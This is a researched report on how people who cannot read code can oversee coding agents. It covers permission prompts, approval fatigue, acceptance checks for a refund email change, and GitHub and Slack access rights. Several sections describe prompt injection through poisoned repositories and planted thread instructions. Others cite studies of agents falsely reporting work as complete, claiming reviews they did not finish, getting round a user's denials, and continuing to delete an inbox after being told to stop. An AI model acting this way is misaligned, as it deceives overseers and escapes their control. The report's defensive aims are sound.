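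Anthropic also found that users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of permission prompts in ordinary use. This is weaker evidence of careless approval than it seems, because most of those commands are safe and approving them is correct.

A much larger but looser set of data comes from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* covers 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. The average player missed a third of the threats, but the rate depended heavily on the type of command:

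| Type of command | Example | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Delete everything on the computer | 11.7% |
| Lasting change to the system | Add a hidden scheduled job | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running outside code | Contact an unknown server | 33.4% |
| Reading things the task doesn't need | Open a file of cloud passwords | 35.0% |

Players were good at spotting commands that look destructive. They were much worse at spotting commands that quietly read or sent data, although stolen passwords can do as much damage as deleted files. The threat they missed most often was "npm run analyze", which 64.7 percent of players approved. It ran a script that sent data to an outside server, and the game showed that script in the agent's history just above the prompt. Players missed three threats of this kind 52.5 percent of the time, compared with 28.4 percent for other attacks that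 sent data out or ran outside code.

Players also blocked many safe commands. Nearly half refused to let the agent delete old build files, a routine step that uses a command that looks dangerous. Only about a fifth caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

About 34 percent of the commands in the game were threats, which is far too high to be realistic. Players also knew to look for threats and were under artificial time pressure. An employer can therefore learn very little from the overall miss rate. Differences in the miss rate between types of command are more useful, because every player faced the same conditions.

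The game attracted attention on Hacker News, a site popular with programmers, so its players were probably more technical than the support manager. The manager would very likely be worse at reading commands than those players or Anthropic's testers. But technical knowledge doesn't guarantee that someone will notice a compromised agent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that the researchers had secretly turned against them, then asked whether anything had seemed unusual. Among those who had seen only a general warning at the start, 8.6 percent had noticed something. In one scenario, the agent recommended a malicious code library, and none of the technical professionals noticed, compared with 8.1 percent of the other participants. That difference may be chance, because so few people in either group noticed anything, and most of the sample had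 university degrees. Li and colleagues suggest that the experts were busy judging the quality of the answer and took the process behind it for granted.

### Why the results differ so much

Hossain and colleagues tested approval screens on 80 volunteers, who judged requests from agents handling email, documents and purchasing. The comparison includes their simplest and fullest screens because their results help explain the other results.

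| Test | What people saw | Share of bad actions | Bad actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan, approving every action | Plain-language descriptions | 7 in 18 | 59.6% |
| Anthropic | Technical commands | One per session | 13.6% |
| scalex.dev | Technical commands and a history | About a third | About two thirds |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | A short description | Half | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest screen | The original request, linked history and combined effect | Half | 75.8% |

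A "bad action" ranges from an unwanted lounge pass to a command that could wreck a computer, so the figures in the last column are not directly comparable. Still, technical language alone cannot explain Anthropic's 13.6 percent, because the players of the game also read raw commands and stopped two thirds of the threats.

The players knew there were threats and met one in about every three commands. Anthropic's testers had no such warning and met a single dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones. When nearly every prompt is harmless, approving without reading nearly always gives the right result, and people learn this quickly. Threats are even rarer at work. In every test where people did well, at least a third of cases had something seriously wrong, so there is good reason to expect a support manager to do worse in everyday work.

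Approval fatigue, the tendency to pay less attention as prompts accumulate, makes things worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) gives the example of two safeguards, one that sends its reviewer five actions a day and another that sends five hundred. It argues that the first reviewer is more likely to catch a dangerous action, because the second will be approving actions from habit long before it appears. The paper models the problem and doesn't test people, but users of these tools describe something similar. In Salerno and colleagues' survey of software practitioners, 33.6 percent of those asked said they had become less careful with permission requests over time, while 47.7 percent believed they read them carefully. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests started to look alike.

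Some people stop looking at prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Employers can reduce the pressure a little by removing productivity targets that discourage careful checking, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends. This seems sensible for a support manager who is judged on how many tickets they close.

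Fatigue explains only part of Anthropic's result. Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it only about 17 percent of the time, so most of the failure was present before they had much chance to get tired. Shorter sessions would help, but they would not make these prompts a reliable check.

The information on the screen also affects how many malicious requests people approve. Hossain and colleagues tested this by changing the screen while keeping the scenarios the same. Each of four groups of 20 people judged 12 requests, half of them malicious. The group that saw a short description of the action approved 55.0 percent of the malicious requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3 percent, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log of events reduced it to 32.5 percent. The fourth group saw the same facts as the third, but the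 screen connected them and stated the combined effect, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. This group approved 24.2 percent.

Most of that improvement came from giving people more facts. The improvement from the last step, moving from a log to a statement of consequences, could be due to chance. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. The fuller screens also took about twice as long to read as the short description, and people approved slightly fewer legitimate requests. A median of 33 seconds is reasonable for one important decision but far too long for every command in a long coding session.

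### What descriptions of consequences can do for a non-specialist

Most products do not yet provide such descriptions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed approval designs and found that most prompts in products on the market show a raw command on a single line, from which the support manager can learn almost nothing. If the prompt instead read "This will also change when the finance team hears about late refunds", the manager would know they had not asked for that and could refuse without reading any code. A prompt that read "This will send a copy of every refund email to an address outside the company" would also expose the planted instruction.

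Describing an action's consequence lets the manager decide using knowledge they already have. As with the thread reply about an audit, they might even judge the description better than an engineer would.

But something has to work out the consequence first, and the agent is a poor choice for the same reason that it is a poor source for a list of its own instructions. Yan built a separate system that sorts software tools into kinds such as "deletes" or "spends" by having a language model read each tool's name and description. In a simulation with a "never" rule for each kind of action, it failed to stop 14 percent of the tools that the rule should have covered. It also relies on each tool's description of itself, which an attacker could falsify. The system behind Hossain and colleagues' screen instead records what the agent does and where each file came from, without relying on the agent's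 own account. It recognised 107 of 120 violations in a test without human participants. In the other 13 cases, it missed the violation or reported that it lacked the evidence to decide.

A wrong description may be worse than none. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that people could come to trust a confident but mistaken summary, but they have not yet tested the effect of wrong summaries. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a related problem from three user studies. People missed errors in long lists of an agent's actions, and a redesigned display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong. The display used green ticks to mark requirements as met, sometimes mistakenly. The ticked checklist in the manager's Slack thread could easily have the same effect.

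An accurate description may not reveal that an action is harmful. "Runs the project's tests" accurately describes the command that set off the planted code in the poisoned repositories. To give a more useful description, the system would have to analyse the code to find out what the tests do when they run. Descriptions can also fail when a violation depends on a chain of several earlier steps. For these violations, Hossain and colleagues' screen did no better than the plain log, with 7 of 30 malicious requests approved in each case. The refund setting is a mild example of such a chain.

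Even a perfect description leaves the decision to the person. Yan's participants knew exactly what "read your private messages" meant. Those who allowed it either didn't mind or weren't thinking about whether they had asked for it. Showing the original request next to the action might prompt people to consider that question. Hossain and colleagues showed the request this way, but they added the log at the same time, so they cannot tell which of the two helped.

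*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence about how people oversee an agent when they can follow what it is doing. In the study, 22 people watched recordings of an agent operating websites that contained manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes. Participants often stopped the agent at the first unexpected step, for instance when it accepted terms and conditions without scrolling through them. For 10 of the 16 designs, they avoided the manipulation more often when overseeing the agent than when doing the tasks themselves, and for two they avoided it less often. They often avoided a manipulation without recognising it.

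This suggests that a person can stop an agent at the right moment without fully diagnosing the problem, which is encouraging for non-specialists. But most people have some idea of what buying rubbish bags online should look like. The manager doesn't know what an agent editing code should look like, and so can't tell which steps are unusual. Descriptions of each step's consequences would help the manager notice when something unexpected is happening.

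Tang and colleagues also found that people focused more narrowly on the path the agent had chosen. Participants reported noticing fewer manipulative designs than when they worked alone, and several never looked at the products the agent had passed over. A manager reading a list of what the agent did could likewise forget to check what it left out, such as the website's refund page, which still has the three-day promise.

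Non-specialists may do better to focus on the plan an agent presents before it starts than on its individual commands. Anthropic found that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. This shows that users engage with plans, but not that they catch danger, since they may reject a plan because they want something done differently. A plan also comes only once, before any damage, and can be written in ordinary language. If the agent in the refund task had written "change the refund period setting from 3 to 10 days", the manager might have asked what else used that setting.

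Agents don't always stick to their plans. Mittal and colleagues collected 6,623 descriptions of agent failures from Reddit, and in 11.5 percent of them the agent had departed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had agreed to. People post about what annoys them, so this figure doesn't show how often such departures happen overall. The reports are still a reason for software to compare the finished work with the plan and list anything extra for the manager.

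When a user refuses an action, the agent usually looks for another way to finish the task. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on. The interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected those refusals. A manager who clicks "deny" when an agent asks to send customer data to one address may have ruled out only that address. They would do better to add a message that rules out the outcome, such as "don't send customer data outside the company at all".

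Such a message is still only text, and the agent may ignore it. Yan describes an AI safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

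## Judging finished work without reading the code

The manager has to answer a permission prompt immediately, but can take their time over a finished change. By then the thread contains a ticked checklist, a short summary, a link and perhaps a preview of the new refund email. The manager must decide whether that is enough evidence to tell the engineer that the work is right.

### Three claims about a finished change

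"It works" can mean that the change does what the manager asked, that it does nothing else, or that it is safe to release. The refund email change does what the manager asked if every customer who should see "ten business days" sees it. But if the agent also changed the setting that times the finance warning, the change did more than the manager asked.

The third claim covers faults that appear only when somebody misuses the software or conditions are unusual. Suppose the agent adds a link to the email so that customers can track their refund. The link works and the rest of the shop behaves as before, but anyone who changes the order number in the web address can read another customer's details.

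| Evidence | It does what I asked | It does nothing else | It is safe to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview | Yes, for the cases shown | Only for the screens or messages shown | No |
| Passing tests | For requirements that somebody wrote a test for | In part, if older tests cover the rest of the software | Only against attacks that somebody wrote a test for |
| The agent's summary | A claim to check | Useful if it mentions an extra change, but silence shows nothing | No |

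The preview is the manager's best evidence because they can compare it with what they know about refunds. But each preview covers only one case, so partial refunds need a separate preview.

### What summaries and tests are worth

Agents' summaries are wrong often enough that nobody should accept work based on a summary alone. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents with records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37.2 percent). "Unsupported" includes claims that may have been true but went beyond what was in the records.

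They also sorted 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then taken back. In 69.3 percent of these, the agent had overstated its success, often after doing real work. One agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the result to the wrong repository. A non-specialist would probably not have noticed this mistake. Another agent raised a search limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything, although the search page still requested only 100 results. Anyone who tried the search and counted the results could have found this error, so a preview is also a good way to check an agent's summary.

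Other studies had results more favorable to agents. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that the descriptions on agents' pull requests generally match the edits. But a description can match the edits and still be wrong about what they achieve. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) found that, in small repositories with a tempting shortcut, most agents never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut. Agents seem to make more false claims on harder work. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which asked agents to build and modify other agents, 13 of 33 modified agents that ran made a claim about their own work that the records contradicted.

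If the manager replied "please check everything again", the answer would have the same weakness. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models large sets of files to review and asked them to state what they had covered. In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80.4 percent of those runs, it claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2 percent of the planted defects, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that had opened every file. The researchers designed these jobs to demand thoroughness, so an agent rechecking one email would probably do better.

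Passing tests are stronger evidence than a summary, but it matters who wrote them. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, kept a set of tests hidden from the agents. In 11 of 36 steps, Codex reported a task complete with all tests passing when fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. A rules file in the repository conflicted with the task, and Codex followed the rule, adding a requirement nobody had asked for, and its own tests passed. The 11 steps came from only four small repositories, and the three other agents followed the task instead, so the result doesn't show how often this happens. But any agent that misunderstands a request can write tests that confirm the misunderstanding.

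### Who finds silent defects

A silent defect is a fault in finished work that passes the checks provided. The altered refund setting is a silent defect if no test covers the finance warning.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. Each task asked for one function, such as one that works out what each member of a club owes. The researchers controlled the agent's first answer, which was correct in two tasks, contained a silent defect in two, and in the other two failed visibly and included a comment pointing out the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Their code had to pass a set of supplied checks before they handed in each task, and the instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functionality.

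People easily noticed the visible failures. They resolved 28 (39 percent) of the 71 silent defects for which the study has a result. Programmers who rated themselves more skilled did better.

| Self-rated Python skill | People | Silent defects resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

The beginners' figure comes from only six people, who resolved two defects between them, and one more success would have raised it to about 25 percent. The study admitted only people who knew basic Python, so even its beginners could read and write simple scripts. It therefore didn't test anyone like the support manager, though it gives little reason to hope that they would do better.

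People who often handed multi-step jobs to an AI agent were not measurably better at finding its mistakes, so a year of daily practice may not help a manager much.

People were also usually confident when they had missed the defect. In 34 of those 43 tasks (79 percent), they rated their confidence that the work met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. An engineer will therefore learn very little by asking the manager "Are you sure?" Asking "How thoroughly did you check?" is slightly better, because people rated their own thoroughness at 4.14 on average when they had caught the defect and 3.49 when they had missed it. They also spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 on those where they failed, but some of the extra time presumably went on repairs.

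Dissanayake and colleagues then traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Attempts, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Resolved the defect | 26 |

People resolved two more defects by other routes, including reading the code.

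The billing task shows how these stages differ. The function had to add up each member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancellations, but the agent's version ignored refunds as well. Someone could rerun the supplied example, or ask the agent to check its code, and still see nothing wrong. A test with a cancelled charge would check a real requirement but miss this fault. A test with a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the function would show the full charge when the member should owe nothing. The person then had to notice that the total was wrong, correct how the function handled refunds and test again.

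Nine of the 12 people who encountered this defect resolved it, the best result for any task. Only one of 12 resolved the defect in the hardest task, where the agent merged back-to-back classes in the same room as if they overlapped.

In 25 attempts, by far the largest loss at any stage, participants did some checking but didn't check the right thing. Choosing what to check requires some idea of what can go wrong with refunds or room bookings, and a support manager has that for refunds. Skill with code probably also helped participants choose, since a programmer can see that no line subtracts the refunds. Participants also ran their tests in Python and made the repairs themselves, neither of which the manager could do. The results are discouraging for a non-specialist working alone, but less so for one who picks the test cases and has somebody else run them.

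Seeing the agent fail may make people more careful for a while. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent completed a task correctly in between. The second figure comes from just six people. The study also used short exercises with planted faults, and some participants said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher.

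### Finishing a task and finding its faults

The results of a far larger study seem to conflict with this. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each transcript, inferred the user's occupation where it could, and judged whether the user had achieved their goal. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached "verified success" 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for people in other occupations. With partial successes included, the figures were 89 and 88 percent.

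Knowledge of the task made a bigger difference than occupation. Users who seemed to be novices reached verified success in 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for those rated intermediate or higher. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but can state exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce and catches the case it gets wrong at month-end. The rating is a little circular, because the model used what users asked the agent to verify and how often they corrected it, and people who do those things well are more likely to end up with proof of success. Still, the pattern held when Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work and similar value.

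Both studies can be right, because completing a task is different from finding defects in the result. Verified success required the model's judgement plus at least one piece of firm evidence, such as passing tests, a saved change or the user confirming that it worked. A silent defect doesn't prevent any of these. When people in the Python study missed a defect, the checks had passed and they were usually confident, so most of those failures could have counted as verified successes. Managers had the highest rate of verified success of any occupation in Anthropic's data. Anthropic thinks this may be partly because they are more likely to confirm that they got what they wanted.

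Anthropic's users also chose their own projects, and people outside software may have chosen simpler ones. Anthropic could not see whether anyone later used the code, or what happened if they did. A support manager may well get a working refund email nearly as often as an engineer but be much less likely to discover that the change has delayed the finance warning.

The accountant catches the month-end error because it produces a figure that an accountant can see is wrong. Knowing the task helps much less with faults that leave every visible result looking right, as most security flaws do.

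### Code that works but is not safe

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether code worked and whether it was safe. They collected 150 real security flaws, removed the code around each one and asked agents to rewrite it. Each flaw was used for three tasks, with the missing code ranging from a few functions to a large part of the program. The instructions described what the code should do but did not mention security. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked and whether a known attack on it succeeded.

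Six agents produced working code in 73.6 to 91.3 percent of the 450 tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure in 25.1 percent.

In one task, Kimi K3 rebuilt the part of a program that imports uploaded archives. It wrote 33 of its own checks, and found and fixed a fault with damaged files. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four hidden security tests. It had used a file reader that creates any kind of object an uploaded file specifies, which can let an attacker run their own commands. Someone previewing the feature with an ordinary archive would see the contents arrive correctly and wouldn't see the security flaw.

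These figures show that a working feature is weak evidence of a safe one, but they do not mean that three quarters of all agent-written code is unsafe. Every task came from a place where a serious flaw had already occurred, and the selection favoured difficult cases. A change to an email's wording, by contrast, gives an attacker very little to work with.

Newer models produce secure code more often, but still far less often than they produce working code. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, which introduced a similar benchmark called SusVibes, reported that an agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code in 57 percent of tasks and secure code in 11.8 percent. On tasks from the same benchmark, Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, reported 87.2 percent and 37.4 percent for Claude Fable 5.1, after removing answers that the model had apparently memorised. The scoring differs, so the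 size of the improvement is uncertain. Compagna's company, Endor Labs, also sells security tools, so it has an interest in showing that AI-written code is still insecure. Whatever the benchmark results, nobody can tell which changes are secure without reading them all, as Haynes (2026) observes on the company's blog in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*.

A non-specialist can do something about flaws that arise when safety depends on a rule nobody has stated, such as which data a reply may reveal. Wu and colleagues found that agents did worst on tasks of this kind. Pooled over the six agents, 0.7 percent of attempts were working and secure, though only 8 of the 150 flaws were of this type. Agents did best where safety depends on careful coding, such as not writing past the end of a block of memory, with 34.3 percent of attempts working and secure.

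Wu and colleagues then added one sentence to every task, asking for code that was secure as well as functional. For three of the four models they retested, the share of results that both worked and were secure rose by between 15.6 and 21.5 percentage points, to 46.2 percent at best. The added sentence hardly helped with the unstated rules, because the agent still had to guess what they were. The support manager knows some of these rules and can write them into the request, for example "a customer may see only their own refunds". The experiment did not test such specific rules, but they give the agent information that the general reminder leaves out.

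It is also worth asking the agent to check its own work for security flaws. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) found that agents often copy flaws from surrounding code. In real C and C++ projects, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower when similar code nearby was insecure than when it was secure, although the effect was small in a simpler test with web applications. When the researchers asked agents to review their flawed code, the agents recognised the flaw in 69.9 percent of cases. A manager who receives a warning can pass it to an engineer. A report of no problems is less informative, because the agents in the study missed the flaw in about three cases out of ten.

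### Acceptance checks for refunds

An acceptance check is a situation with the right answer written next to it. Writing one takes knowledge of the business and no knowledge of code. For the refund email, the manager might write these:

| Situation | What should happen | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full refund of a $40 order to a card | The email gives $40 and "up to ten business days" | Does what I asked |
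| Refund of $15 on a $40 order | The email gives $15 and "up to ten business days" | Does what I asked |
| Refund as store credit | The email still tells the customer to use the credit straight away | Does nothing else |
| Refund that has not arrived after four days | The finance team still gets its usual warning | Does nothing else |
| Charge of $40 and refund of $40 | The customer's balance is zero | Does nothing else |
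| One refund to one customer | The shop sends one email, to one address | Does nothing else |
| A different customer opens the refund link | They see nothing about the order | Safe to release |

The balance check comes from the billing task. It takes a minute to write and the manager can reuse it whenever an agent works on refunds, so it is worth including even for a change of wording. Other tasks need different cases. If the agent were changing how the shop calculates refunds, the manager would add two partial refunds on one order, a refund larger than the original payment and an order cancelled before the customer paid.

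The manager should write down the expected answers before seeing the agent's work. People in the Python study produced evidence of the defect in 35 attempts, and in five of those they looked at it without realising what it meant. Someone who has already written "balance is zero" is less likely to see $40 on the screen and carry on. Dissanayake and colleagues did not test this or any other remedy, so the benefit is plausible but unproven.

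Some of the rows require the manager to talk to other departments. The manager may not know that the finance warning exists, so they have to ask the finance team what normally happens when a refund is late. The warehouse and the people who handle disputed payments may have similar answers. Asking these questions is the manager's best way to check that the change has no other effects, because each department can describe what it expects to see without knowing how the software produces it.

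An engineer has to set up a test copy of the shop for the checks, with invented customers and a way to move the date forward. The agent can then run the checks, and an engineer can turn them into automated tests for later changes. The manager should still ask to see the resulting emails and balances, because a line reading "7 of 7 passed" doesn't show who wrote the tests or what they measured.

It also helps to run every case on the old version first. Wu and colleagues accepted a security test only if it failed on the flawed code and passed on the repaired code, which showed that it could detect the flaw. Here, the first two rows should fail on the old version, because the email still contains the three-day promise, and pass on the new one. The other rows should pass on both. If a partial refund passes on the old version, the check is testing the wrong thing. If the balance check fails on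 the old version, the manager has found a fault that the agent did not cause.

Even a good list covers only the situations that somebody thought of. The link check catches one kind of leak but would not catch the file reader that Kimi K3 chose. The check for one email to one address would expose the planted line that sends hidden copies of customer emails, but only if the test copy records every message and recipient. If the planted code ran only in the live shop, all seven checks would pass, and the engineer who reads the diff would have to find it.

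## Access rights for people who start tasks but cannot judge code

Unlike previews, acceptance checks and permission prompts, access rights work even if nobody notices a problem. An agent that can't reach the customer database can't leak it, whatever instructions it has read. Deciding who gets which right is difficult because most products grant several at once.

### Least privilege and borrowed rights

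Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its job requires. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* advises companies to choose staff roles on this basis. To correct the refund email, the agent has to read the shop's code, change a copy of it and run the tests. It doesn't need the customer database or permission to release anything.

The principle is harder to apply when an agent has more access than the person directing it. Suppose the manager can't open the repository that calculates staff bonuses, but the agent can. The manager asks the agent how bonuses work and learns something the company meant to keep from them. Security specialists call a program that lets someone use its access in this way a confused deputy. A stranger can exploit the same weakness by slipping an instruction into the thread, which can make the agent do anything its account allows.

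One remedy is to limit the agent to the access rights of the person directing it. When someone sends Copilot a direct message in Slack, it acts with the permissions of that person's GitHub account. In a shared channel, Copilot works under its own identity, and GitHub instead checks that anyone who starts or steers a code change has write access. GitHub's Slack app needs broad permissions for this, including permission to change code and workflows, so preventing unauthorized changes depends heavily on that check.

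Claude Tag uses the accounts an administrator has set up for each channel, regardless of the members' own access. The administrator should therefore connect a repository to a channel only if everyone there is allowed to know what it contains and to request changes to it.

### Which rights each person needs

"Access to the code" usually covers several rights, which a company could give to different people. The table below shows one suggested way to divide them for the refund shop. Workflows are automated jobs that a repository runs, such as testing a change or releasing a new version. Secrets are the passwords and keys these jobs use.

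| Right | Starter | Agent | Reviewing engineer | Administrator | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read code | If useful | Only the repositories the task needs | Yes | Yes | Reading changes nothing, but code can contain confidential methods or stray passwords |
| Start a task | Yes, in agreed repositories | No | Yes | Yes | Every task needs a person who knows why it exists |
| Edit a branch | Only through the agent | One separate branch | Yes | Only to maintain settings | Work on a separate branch doesn't reach customers |
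| Run workflows | No | Only tests that need no secrets | Yes, after reading the change | Decides which ones need approval | New code could steal the secrets a workflow uses |
| Approve | Can confirm the wording, in addition to the engineer | No | Yes, except for tasks they started | Only if they review as an engineer | Approval should mean that somebody understood the diff |
| Merge | No | No | Yes, after approval | In emergencies | The shop releases automatically after a merge |
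| Release | No | No | Through the usual automated route | Maintains that route | A manual release can skip every check |
| Use secrets or customer data | No | Test accounts and invented customers | For a specific job | Manages secrets, but needs no customer data | An agent can leak only what it can reach |

The last row covers access through the agent. The manager sees customer records all day in the support system and can keep doing so.

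Some of these rights are hard to separate. Because the shop releases after every merge, anyone who can merge can also release. In a small company, the administrator is probably an engineer too. On GitHub, anyone with the Admin role can merge into a protected branch without an approving review, so the shop should give that role to as few people as possible.

### GitHub's agent, step by step

An administrator first decides where the Copilot agent may work. For business customers, GitHub's page on managing access describes the agent as off until an administrator enables it, while the newer Slack page describes it as on until an owner turns it off, so administrators should check the setting itself. Once the agent is on, people can use it in every repository that nobody has excluded.

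Suppose the support manager has write access and asks Copilot to correct the refund email. Copilot creates a new branch, a separate version of the code, whose name begins with "copilot/". It can push changes only to that branch, so the main code stays unchanged. If someone calls Copilot from an existing pull request, it works on that pull request's branch instead.

GitHub's *Application card* describes the agent as having access to a single repository, but a session started from Slack can now cover up to 11 if the person starting it has write access to all of them. According to *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, from GitHub's owner, Microsoft, the agent also ignores content exclusions, a setting administrators use to keep Copilot out of chosen files, and can read and change those files.

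While Copilot works, a firewall limits which internet addresses it can contact. By default, it allows GitHub's own services and sites from which programmers commonly download software. If the firewall blocks a connection, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request with the address and the command that tried to reach it. The firewall could stop code like that in the poisoned repositories from sending data out. A manager who can open the pull request could ask an engineer about an unfamiliar address in the warning.

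According to GitHub, though, the firewall covers only programs that the agent starts through its command line. It doesn't cover connected outside tools or the steps that prepare the agent's environment, and sophisticated attacks may get around it. It also works only inside GitHub Actions, the service that runs workflows. Tasks from Slack run in a separate cloud sandbox, so by GitHub's description the firewall doesn't protect the refund task. The sandbox may have its own network limits, which an administrator could check by asking the agent to fetch a harmless page from an address that isn't on the list.

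When Copilot pushes its changes, the repository's workflows normally wait until someone with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows". GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) compares the agent to an outside contributor to an open-source project, whose code shouldn't run alongside a company's secrets until somebody has looked at it. Waiting for approval slows testing, so GitHub lets repository administrators turn this step off, but it warns that unreviewed code could then gain write access to the repository or read its secrets.

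GitHub asks whoever approves a workflow run to inspect the changes first, especially any changes to the workflow files. The approver needs write access, but GitHub doesn't say that the person who started the task can't be the approver. A manager with write access could probably approve the run, even though they can't inspect the changes.

Finally, a person has to review and merge the draft pull request, because Copilot can't approve it, merge it or mark it as ready for review. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, the person who asked for the pull request can't approve it either if the repository requires approvals. If the shop's repository requires none, a manager with write access could mark the draft as ready and merge it alone. The restriction therefore has little effect until an administrator requires at least one approval.

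### What else comes with write access

GitHub intends its lowest role, Read, for people who want to view or discuss a project without contributing code, which describes the support manager well. But the manager needs the Write role, two levels higher, to start a Copilot task. A company that wants its support staff to use Copilot directly therefore has to give them rights designed for people who regularly contribute code.

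The restriction on approving one's own request doesn't solve this. Two support managers with write access could each approve the work that the other had requested, and every change would have the required approval without anyone having read the code. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes several rules that administrators can use to narrow the role:

| What someone with Write could do | How it might go wrong | What an administrator can do |
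|---|---|---|
| Approve other people's pull requests | Support managers approve each other's tasks | Require approval from a named team of engineers |
| Dismiss a review that blocks a merge | A manager in a hurry removes an engineer's objection | Name the people who may dismiss reviews |
| Set the result of an automated check | Someone marks a failed test as passed | Accept results only from the testing service |
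| Add changes after approval | A manager asks the agent for "one more small thing" | Cancel approvals when the diff changes |
| Change the list of code owners, the people who must approve changes to certain files | Someone removes the engineers from the list | Make engineers the owners of the list itself |
| Run workflows and change secrets | A workflow uses a password that the starter should never control | Keep sensitive secrets out of repositories where non-specialists have Write |

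The named team is the most important of these. The manager's approval may still count towards the total, but it can't replace an engineer's. GitHub also requires the team to have write access, so the shop would have two groups with the same role, distinguished only by team membership. Somebody has to update the team's membership when people change jobs.

The limit on dismissing reviews is recent. The newsletter Main Branch reported that anyone with write access could previously dismiss a review that was blocking a merge. A company that wrote its rules before the change should check whether it has since named who may dismiss reviews.

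A higher role can make matters worse. GitHub recommends Maintain for project managers who need to manage a repository without access to "sensitive or destructive actions". But Maintain also lets them push directly to branches protected by GitHub's older rules. A project manager who can't read code could receive that right because the role's description matches their job title. GitHub's newer rulesets don't grant this exception automatically, and administrators choose who may bypass them.

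The shop could instead leave the manager without write access and have an engineer start the task. The manager describes the problem in the thread, and the engineer then mentions Copilot there. This takes the engineer only a few seconds if the request is clear. But the engineer counts as the requester and can't approve the result, so the shop needs a second engineer to review it. A company with only one engineer would have to weaken the approval rule to work this way.

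Other products leave more of this to the customer. Charlie Labs, which makes a coding agent called Charlie, recommends requiring a pull request for every change and approval from a team of trusted people. It describes these rules as GitHub settings that the customer controls, not as a guarantee of its own product. Charlie can't bypass the rules, but the customer has to set them up first.

Claude Tag avoids the problem of write access, because a manager with no account on the repository can't approve or merge anything there. But joining a channel can be enough to direct an agent that does have access, so the administrator has to watch channel membership closely. This is probably the better arrangement for people who start tasks but can't judge code, as long as the agent's own account can't merge and an engineer has to approve its work.

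### Tasks from Slack, Teams, Jira and Linear

GitHub requires write access to start Copilot from any of these four products. But in Slack, Teams and Linear, Copilot also reads what everyone else in the conversation writes. GitHub's *Integrating Copilot cloud agent with Linear* presents this as a way for people without repository access to help guide the work. The support manager can help guide the work this way, and so can anyone else who can post in the same conversation.

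In Slack, the agent may also work in the wrong repository. Each channel has a default repository, and if nobody has chosen one, Copilot uses the repository from the first session there. A change to the default affects everyone in the channel, so a colleague's change could send the manager's next request to a different part of the shop's code. The manager should name the repository in the request if they know it, or ask an engineer to set the default.

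GitHub told Slack users in August that anyone who joined a task's channel could redirect or stop the agent. According to its current documentation, only people with write access can steer the agent, so the shop should check whether the manager can still stop a session. Stopping an unfinished task rarely does much damage, so a company can safely let more people stop tasks than start them.

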